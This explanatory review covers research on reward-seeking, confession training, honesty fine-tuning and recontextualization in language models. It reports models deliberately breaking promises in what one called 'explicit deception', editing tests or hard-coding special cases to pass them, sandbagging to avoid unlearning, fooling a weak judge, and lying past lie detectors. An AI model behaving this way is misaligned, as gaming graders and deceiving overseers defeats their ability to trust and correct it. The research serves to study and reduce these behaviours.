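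Anthropic had already used such documents to teach Llama 3.3 70B about 52 biases of reward models. In another experiment, it trained models on documents about a fictional Claude that is driven to maximise reward. A model trained on texts like these might imitate the character. Højmark and colleagues therefore checked by hand that their descriptions covered what each party prefers and not how AI models respond.

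The researchers' first experiment taught the model only one party's preference, and it failed. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns its grader rewards comprehensions might infer that users like them too. The researchers call this belief transfer. To prevent it, they gave the grader and a rival authority opposite preferences.

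### The grader gap

The final method uses two copies of the same model. One copy trains on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. The other trains on documents with those preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, with prompts that mention neither preference. The grader gap is

(rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them and users prefer loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions)

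If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points. The table compares this gap with those of two other hypothetical models.

| What mostly guides the model | Grader rewards comprehensions | Users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 70% | 20% | +50 |
| Users | 20% | 70% | −50 |
| Its own habits | 60% | 60% | 0 |

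A gap of zero could mean that the model cares about neither party, cares about both equally, or fails to recall the documents while coding.

When the researchers compare different tasks and styles, they usually convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. Rates of 70% and 20% then differ by 2.23, and rates of 99% and 90% differ by 2.40, although the second pair is only nine percentage points apart. Without the conversion, a strong habit could hide a change in behaviour by keeping both rates close to 0% or 100%.

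### Growth during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, before any safety training. They used three style choices and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six authority pairs, three styles and two directions.

Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the grader gap grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against all three rivals. The gaps between the other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The researchers conclude that the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

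That comparison is weaker than it looks. If the model gave users and the leadership about equal weight, becoming more responsive to every document would leave the gap between them near zero but widen any lead the grader already had. A proper test would need two non-grader authorities, one with a clear lead over the other.

The growth also varied by task. On the short Python tasks, the researchers put the probability that the gap had grown at almost 100% for every rival. On a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, they put the probability that the grader's lead over users had grown at only 17%. All of these results come from a single training run.

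### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers repeated the experiment with honesty because, unlike quotation marks, it has moral importance. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.

They then gave the model a coding task that it could complete only with a restricted tool. To get the necessary access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

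| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

In a hand-picked transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it kept its word. It decided to make the promise and break it, and called this "explicit deception".

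The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same rate before it trained on the documents, so the 87% isn't evidence that they made the model less honest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty had a larger effect, making the model keep its promise most of the time. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect, whichever grader the documents described.

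The documents describe situations much like this task, so the model didn't have to generalise far. In a second, somewhat different test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Its behaviour again depended much more on the grader's supposed preference at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

These results concern o3 before safety training, so they don't show how far the released model's honesty depended on its grader.

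### Checking the method on models with known habits

To check that the gap measures what they intended, Højmark and colleagues needed models whose motives they already knew something about. Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained to hack rewards. Both had learned during RL to pass coding tests by editing the test files.

The researchers expected the two hackers to have larger grader gaps than the original models, because a model that learns to cheat in many ways is more likely to have learned to work out what earns reward. But a model can also hack rewards out of narrow habit, and a reward-seeker may behave well because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

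On short Python tasks, the gaps were larger in the reward-hacking models than in the originals. The average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that training had affected the gpt-oss model more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the reward-hacking models had learned something broader than that trick. The Kimi result is harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader, and Kimi is another company's model. On the promise task, Kimi's gaps were smaller or negative.

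The researchers also fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They collected examples in which the model had obeyed an instruction to favour one party, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own goal, and trained on the result. On the short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each of the three models had been trained to please. For the model trained to please the grader, the grader's lead over users was 81 points for comprehensions.

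On the other three coding tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. It named users as its priority in 82% of direct questions, while the grader-pleasing version named the grader in 99%. Training had still moved the gap towards users on all four tasks. This suggests that the method is better at detecting a change between related models than at determining which authority a single model serves.

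The three models are also a limited test because the researchers adopted the two-sided design after the one-sided version failed on models of the same kind. Redwood's models are more independent evidence. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the project, adds that each of these checks gives only a yes or no. It suggests using a model in which researchers can vary the preference for an authority by known amounts, to see whether the measured gap changes to match.

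### Other explanations for the rise

Later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often while coding, so they may only have been better at recalling them. When asked directly, however, every checkpoint could name the preferences it had learned. Højmark and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference from the documents. The gap still grew against each rival, with a probability of at least 99.7%. But at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers qualified on each of the ten tasks the researchers had added to their original four.

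While coding, the models almost never mentioned any authority except the grader, so the selected answers are mostly ones in which the model was already thinking about the grader. The check therefore doesn't rule out that training made the grader come to mind more easily without changing which party the model would choose when it thought of both. The researchers' definition of reward-seeking covers either change, but reminding the model what users want might correct only the first. In the transcript about the broken promise, the model recalled both parties and sided with the grader, but that is one example.

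Longer reasoning is a less likely explanation, because the gap also grew among answers of similar length. The result also did not depend on the use of log-odds, since the raw percentages showed the same trend.

The late checkpoint might have found a grader that cares about quotation marks more believable than a chief executive who does. When the researchers asked the checkpoints to rate the documents' realism, the late one gave slightly lower ratings for all four authorities, with no clear sign of a growing bias towards the grader. They consider this weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document in its prompt may not reflect how firmly it believes that document after training on it.

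Another possible explanation is that o3 had become more of a programmer, and graders are more closely associated with programming than users or executives are. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, but they haven't run that test. They point out that the gap also grew on tasks about things like falsified reports and disabled monitors. The model still had to write Python in all of those tasks, so this result only partly answers the objection.

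The model might also have recognised that the documents were fake. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs of this and found one, an answer in which a reward-hacking model raised the possibility that the information about grading was a red herring. The search would have missed any suspicion that a model didn't write down. More capable models may be better at detecting invented facts, which could make the method less useful over time.

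### What else the fine-tuning changes

The researchers measured the fine-tuned copies but drew conclusions about the original model. They assumed that the documents changed only the intended beliefs but didn't test this assumption broadly on unrelated prompts.

The models also changed in other ways after training on the documents. The gpt-oss reward hacker had learned to edit test files, but afterwards it did so in only 2% of attempts, the same rate as the original model. It still passed an impossible test by writing special cases into its code more often than the original model did, 39% of the time compared with 16%. In a separate set of conflicts, the models trained to please one authority sided with the intended party 67–72% of the time before training on the documents and 37–46% afterwards. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* attributes part of the risk to the software, which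 stored both rounds of training in the same LoRA adapter, so the second could overwrite the first.

In the follow-up, the researchers tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark, to see whether it would deliberately underperform. The model sometimes concluded that the unlearning had already happened, and did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer clever enough to do well.

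Fine-tuning a released model may also undo its safety training. If the model misbehaves after training on the documents, the new belief may have revealed an existing motive, or the fine-tuning may have weakened that safety training. This matters less for the o3 checkpoints, which had no safety training to undo. A better test would add the documents at the end of pretraining and then repeat all the later training, but this would take much more compute.

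The amount of training is also difficult to get right. With too little, models could answer questions about the documents but didn't think of them while coding. With too much, they began to produce text in the style of the documents. The researchers adjusted their method repeatedly before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the model does little reward-seeking or that the experiment was badly tuned. They also tried a faster method, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has the claims in its prompt, but the model learned both the claims and that they were fake.

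Researchers can also alter a model's activations directly. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader. This lowered the model's reward in training tasks and changed its behaviour, mainly in style and presentation. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

### Why the model follows the grader

A large grader gap doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model may want approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval now to avoid being modified, so that it can pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their results fit either. According to the follow-up, the first is more likely in current models and the second is far more dangerous.

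Redwood Research objects that researchers have defined the category too loosely, since several related motives are at least as plausible as a desire for reward and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues use an especially broad definition. Their "grader" can be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor watching a deployed model, and a model might care about only one of these.

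*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes changing a different belief to tell these motives apart. Researchers would keep the grader's preferences the same and vary whether the grader has any power over what happens to the model's long-term goals. A model that values approval for its own sake should behave the same in both cases, while one that seeks approval to serve a later goal should stop seeking it from a grader that can't affect that goal.

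## Trials of honesty training and altered training prompts

If developers could train a model to report its own faults, they could catch bluffing and cheating that the original grader had missed. But the reports need a grader too, and a model rewarded for honest reports may learn to say what it believes about its own behaviour, or it may learn to say what the grader accepts. These two habits lead to different reports only when the grader would accept a false report or reject a true one.

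### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking earned a separate reward for reporting on itself. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks for a confession, which lists every instruction and constraint the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A reward model scores only the confession, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

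Because the answer and the report are rewarded separately, admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward for its answer. Suppose a model cheats on a coding test and its answer earns a reward of 1. If a single grader scored the answer and the report together, the model could lose that reward by admitting it cheated. With separate rewards, it keeps the 1 and earns more for explaining how it cheated.

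OpenAI tested the model on tasks that differed from its training and were designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the model would have failed to confess in a higher share of the cases where it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 40% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess in 11% of those.

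*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might confess honestly even to a judge it could fool. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. The model might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a false confession, but it can easily show how it cheated. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession has a higher expected reward than a false one.

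More generally, suppose the judge accepts a true admission with probability v and a false denial with probability f. If both earn the same reward when accepted, honesty earns more reward on average when v is greater than f, much as it did for bug reports when pr/b was above 1.

OpenAI tested this with a weak judge that scored both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the wrong answers, but the share of them that the model admitted to rose to nearly 100%.

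### What confessions miss

In OpenAI's tests, almost all the unreported faults came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake and so couldn't confess it.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly accurate even without training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the prompt said that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The model's confessions on this test were worse after training. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to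 stay below the limit, which may be the more important part.

Confessions also follow a fixed format, so Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer every question on the form honestly but never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Monitors that read the model's reasoning don't have this limitation. In many of OpenAI's tests, they did better than monitors that read confessions, though adding a confession sometimes helped. Many of the tests were not ideal for confessions because they measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, which isn't a fault that confessions are designed to report.

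The problem is harder if the judge can't recognise the fault without help. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it wrong. Then v is 95% and f is 99.9%, so the model gets more reward on average by admitting a few trivial faults and leaving out the tampering. This is the human simulator again, because the report with the highest expected reward describes what the judge would conclude, not what the model knows.

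Barak has replied that OpenAI is exploring judges with more computing power than the model they assess, and heavy penalties for leaving tampering out of a confession. The penalties would help only if the judge sometimes detects the tampering. He also expects that training could make models confess honestly by reflex, even when lying might benefit them.

### Admitting small errors

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to admit its faults by supervised fine-tuning, so no grader scored its reports. They started with 385 school-level questions and wrote two short conversations for each. In one, the model answers correctly, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model says yes. In the other, it gives a false answer and then admits it. They trained the model on all 770 conversations, including the false answers, so it learned both to make mistakes and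 to admit them.

They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective in the system prompt. In one, it had to book conference visitors only on American Airlines, even though other airlines were far cheaper. The prompt told it to keep the objective secret. When the researchers asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time when it had none.

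In further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the hidden objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. The fine-tuned model was still about as successful as the original at completing the hidden objectives.

Training a model to admit errors in school questions surprisingly carried over to secret airline bookings, so Li and colleagues changed the training data to investigate why. When they trained the model only on the admissions, with the false answers supplied for it, the effect mostly disappeared. The original GPT-4.1 was already honest about answers supplied in this way, so the training had little to correct. Training it to give false answers without the admissions made it less honest about those answers, and the accuracy of its later admissions fell from 99% to 72%. The full method may therefore work partly by correcting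 dishonesty that training on the false answers creates.

Another experiment used very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. In one version of the training data, the model's reports followed the answer key, so it called its usual answer false. In another, the reports followed what the model apparently believed, so it called its usual answer true and the correct answer false. Training on the first version produced almost no honesty about hidden objectives, while training on the second restored much of the effect. This is good evidence that the model had learned to report what it believes, because the second version's reports were factually wrong.

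It may also explain a later result. *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* describes training on the model's own factual errors, to avoid teaching it to give false answers. This largely preserved the model's accuracy, but its honesty carried over much less to other tests. The researchers found little conclusive evidence to explain why. One possibility is that a model usually believes its genuine mistakes, so training it to call them false teaches it to contradict its beliefs.

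### Side effects and false confessions

After self-report fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 also followed its system prompt less often when the user gave conflicting instructions, in 61% of cases, down from 72%. This complicates the main result, because both the hidden objective and the order to conceal it came from the system prompt. A model that obeyed that prompt less would reveal more secrets even if it were no more honest. Li and colleagues think reduced obedience contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

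One way to avoid such side effects is to leave the working model unchanged and fine-tune a copy to answer questions about what the original did. When Li and colleagues tried this, the copy detected hidden objectives almost as well, but recovered fewer details and was easier to mislead with an innocent cover story. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in a LoRA adapter that is switched off while the main model works, so training the persona can't affect the main model's answers.

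The method may also fail on objectives learned in training, which would matter more than objectives given in a prompt. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* describes a test on a model trained to follow an objective. After self-report fine-tuning, the model no longer followed the objective. It confessed in 4 of 25 attempts, but all four were hallucinations. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, had very similar results, so the objective was probably too fragile for the test to reveal anything about honesty. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced adapters that train a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning, and says they work on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

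A high confession rate can also be misleading. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving asked models about traits such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four such traits on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models confessed on at most 2.5% of them. If a grader rewards any admission, true or false, a model can score well by confessing to things it hasn't done. OpenAI's judge scores accuracy, which should discourage this, but Wu has said false admissions also rose slightly in some of the confession tests.

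### Comparing honesty methods

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of honesty methods on models that had learned or been told to be dishonest. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* says the test set included 32 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. The simplest methods did best. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that general honesty fine-tuning raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65% across five settings, while training on self-reports alone raised it to 52%.

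Models that had learned to lie could often still recognise their own lies. When the researchers separately asked a model to classify its statements, it distinguished lies from honest ones with an AUC of 0.82–0.88. Changing a model's activations to make it more honest worked less well than prompting or fine-tuning. A later version of that approach, in *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, raised the honesty rate from 53.6% to 81.2% on a test of instructed lying.

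Sam Marks, who worked on Anthropic's comparison, distinguishes two ways self-report training might work. It might train a model to tell the truth where it would have lied. Or it might create a separate output channel, such as the confession, in which the model is honest even when it lies elsewhere.

Marks thinks honesty training works, and that it carries over to new situations if it includes cases where the model would otherwise have lied. In three of the five settings, researchers had trained the models to lie about particular facts, and honesty training on unrelated subjects made them lie less about those facts.

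He is more doubtful about the second. Anthropic tried to train models to use a special section of their output only for honest statements, but this worked no better than training them to be honest in general and adding the section at test time. The models told the same lies in the section as in their ordinary answers. He still expects that a separate channel could work, partly because models often reveal things in their reasoning that they leave out of their answers.

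Marks's main objection to the confession results is that there may have been little dishonesty to correct. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before training, and Wu reports that an analysis of its errors at that point found no deliberate omissions. Marks therefore suspects that training mainly made the confessions more thorough.

Barak and Wu accept that this may explain much of the gain, but they don't rule out that the model became more honest. They point out that the tests used a different judge from training, with questions about specific misbehaviour, so the model probably hadn't just learned the training judge's standards. But Wu noticed that the training judge tended to favour longer confessions, and a longer confession gives any judge more chances to find an admission.

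Barak and Marks also disagree about whether confessions would have improved in the word-count experiment without the confession reward, a control OpenAI didn't run. Barak expects they would not have. Marks thinks they might have, because in some unpublished experiments he saw no sign that learning to cheat made a model worse at identifying cheating. Running the control would help settle this. Marks also suggests asking for the confession as an ordinary follow-up question, which resembles removing a visible tag in a data audit. If the model were honest only in the special format, the training would have created a separate channel for honesty.

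Cooney and colleagues found that many models trained to lie may never have believed the opposite of what they said. Such a model is wrong but isn't lying, so a method for making models honest may still work even if it doesn't correct that model's answers. For part of a later dataset of about 200,000 examples, Anthropic therefore first asked a model a question neutrally, and counted a lie only if the model contradicted that answer under pressure.

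In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B on correct guesses of bloggers' gender from their writing, and another on incorrect guesses. Both copies became about 14 percentage points less likely to adopt the Chinese Communist Party's framing when answering questions about subjects that China censors. A developer who had trained only on the correct guesses might have attributed this change to the honesty of the data rather than to fine-tuning itself.

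Africa and Pfau also selected 34 persuasive wrong guesses. A probe they trained on the model's activations recovered the right gender in 74% of them. Training on these guesses made the answers about China somewhat more dishonest but had no effect on a standard test of lying under pressure. Contradicting what the model represents therefore seems to have a small effect, much smaller than in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the model reported on its own answers.

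### Learning to cheat from honest solutions

A team that Alex Turner mentored showed that even removing every bad answer from the training data can fail to prevent misbehaviour, because the remaining answers can still carry traces of the prompt that produced them.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might give 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for a wrong one, and it wrote special cases in 28% of its solutions. They sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only those without special cases, and checked many of these by hand. This left 146 solutions.

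They then fine-tuned the same model on these solutions but removed the instruction to pass the tests at any cost. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When they kept the instruction during training, cheating fell, even though the solutions were the same.

The likely reason is that each training example also contained the model's reasoning. Half of the traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a wrong test. In one, the model noticed the wrong test, considered a workaround and then wrote the correct function anyway. With the instruction removed, such an example teaches the model to think about special cases when nobody has asked for them. Most traces were less suspicious. When a reader asked for a random sample of ten, the researchers judged seven innocent.

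The team trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to test whether the effect depended on hidden signals that pass between copies of the same model. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before the training. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Hidden signals therefore can't fully explain the effect, though they may have contributed to it in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

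The team reported that training on proper solutions with the instruction removed led to nearly as much cheating as standard training on solutions that all cheated. One reader disputed this comparison because the standard training kept the instruction, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to. Someone trying to produce a cheating model would remove the instruction, and the team found that training on cheating solutions without it produced the most cheating of all. The objection is fair and makes the comparison less striking, but it doesn't affect the main finding that cheating rose above its original level.

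Turner thinks the result supports his view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action. Critics replied that training pushes a model towards whatever computation most easily produces the text, even if a different one produced it originally. This experiment can't settle the disagreement, because the suspicious reasoning was part of the text that the model learned to write. Several readers suggested training on the solutions without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable. They also said that their method is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat, since developers don't normally train models this way.

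### Recontextualization

The same team found that the opposite change can reduce misbehaviour. In recontextualization, the model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, or a neutral one, and is then trained on them under a more permissive prompt. Its good answers teach it to behave well even when the prompt invites misbehaviour. If some answers do contain misbehaviour, the model learns to associate it with a prompt that allows it.

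Recontextualization is related to inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on a fixed set of bad examples with prompts that request the bad behaviour. In Anthropic's version of inoculation prompting, a model trained on examples of cheating on tests, with prompts that asked for cheating, did not learn to cheat by default. Recontextualization applies the idea to answers the model writes during training.

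In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini trained on its highest-scoring answers to tasks with a reward that was easy to game, such as a count of keywords. The table also includes the earlier experiment with GPT-4o-mini for comparison.

| Prompt when the model writes | Prompt during training | Change in cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages cheating | Neutral | Rose in GPT-4o-mini, though no training answer cheated |
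| Neutral | Neutral | Rose in GPT-4.1-mini |
| Neutral | Encourages cheating | Fell in GPT-4.1-mini |
| Discourages cheating | Encourages cheating | Fell in GPT-4.1-mini |

The wording of the training prompts mattered, since irrelevant ones did not help. A general invitation to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than a description of the exact trick for each task, so developers may not need to predict every flaw in their reward. The method also improved solutions to programming problems that included an incorrect test case. In another experiment, which rewarded Qwen3-8B-Base for both quality and flattery, recontextualization reduced flattery without lowering quality.

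The most direct test of honesty used a lie detector. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training with one can make a model either more honest or better at evading detection. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught most lies and training kept the model close to its starting point. The recontextualization team used the same setup, in which a truthful answer scored 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. If a model received these scores directly and the detector caught a share d of its lies, lying would score 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d on average. This is higher than the score for a truthful answer when d is below one third, so a model could raise its score by learning which lies escape detection.

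With a detector that caught 70% of the lies in the original data, recontextualization made Llama-3.1-8B less deceptive than standard training did. But the team later found that much of this benefit might have come from GRPO's clipping, which left out many of the answers because the prompt changed between generating the answers and training on them. This kept the model closer to its starting point. Random prompts gave comparable results. The team changed its recommended method, and this experiment no longer shows that the meaning of the prompts made the model more honest.

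Recontextualization also has drawbacks. It can do worse than standard training when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, standard training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization reduced it only to 6.0% and earned less true reward. Models also became slightly worse at following instructions in several experiments. This is unsurprising, because the method often trains them on answers that ignore part of the prompt. In the lie-detector experiment, for example, every training prompt could tell the model to lie, although only about a quarter of its answers were deceptive at the start. The team suspects that the benefit may fade in longer training runs but has not seen this happen.

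### Which trials separate honesty from pleasing the grader

The table shows when an honest model and one that only follows the training signal would behave differently in each trial.

| Trial | When they would differ | What the trial can show |
|---|---|---|
| Confessions with a weak judge | When the judge would prefer a false report to an admission | That confessions became more accurate, but not why |
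| Self-reports on hard questions | When the model believes an answer that the key marks wrong | That honesty spreads better from reports that match the model's beliefs |
| Recontextualization with a lie detector | When a lie would escape the detector | Whether a model stays honest when lying pays, but not that the prompt's meaning is the cause |
| Proper solutions with the instruction removed | Never in training, because every solution was acceptable | That good final answers can still teach bad habits, but nothing about motives |

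The experiment on hard questions most clearly separates honesty from matching the answer key, and it shows that a model can learn to report its beliefs instead of the key. It had no grader, so it does not show whether RL with a judge would teach the same thing. In the word-count experiment, admitting the fault was both honest and well rewarded, so a model that only maximized the judge's score would also have confessed.

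Researchers could test confessions with the method that revealed belief-dependent honesty in o3. They would train one copy of a confession-trained model on documents describing a confession judge that rewards full admissions, and a second copy on documents describing a judge that rewards reporting few faults. Both copies would then do the same tasks, including some with faults that the judge could not detect, and confess in response to the same prompt. If the second copy admitted much less, its honesty would depend on its beliefs about what the judge rewards. The test would also need a control copy trained on documents about an unrelated judge, in case reading about honesty is enough to change the confessions. OpenAI has not reported such a test.
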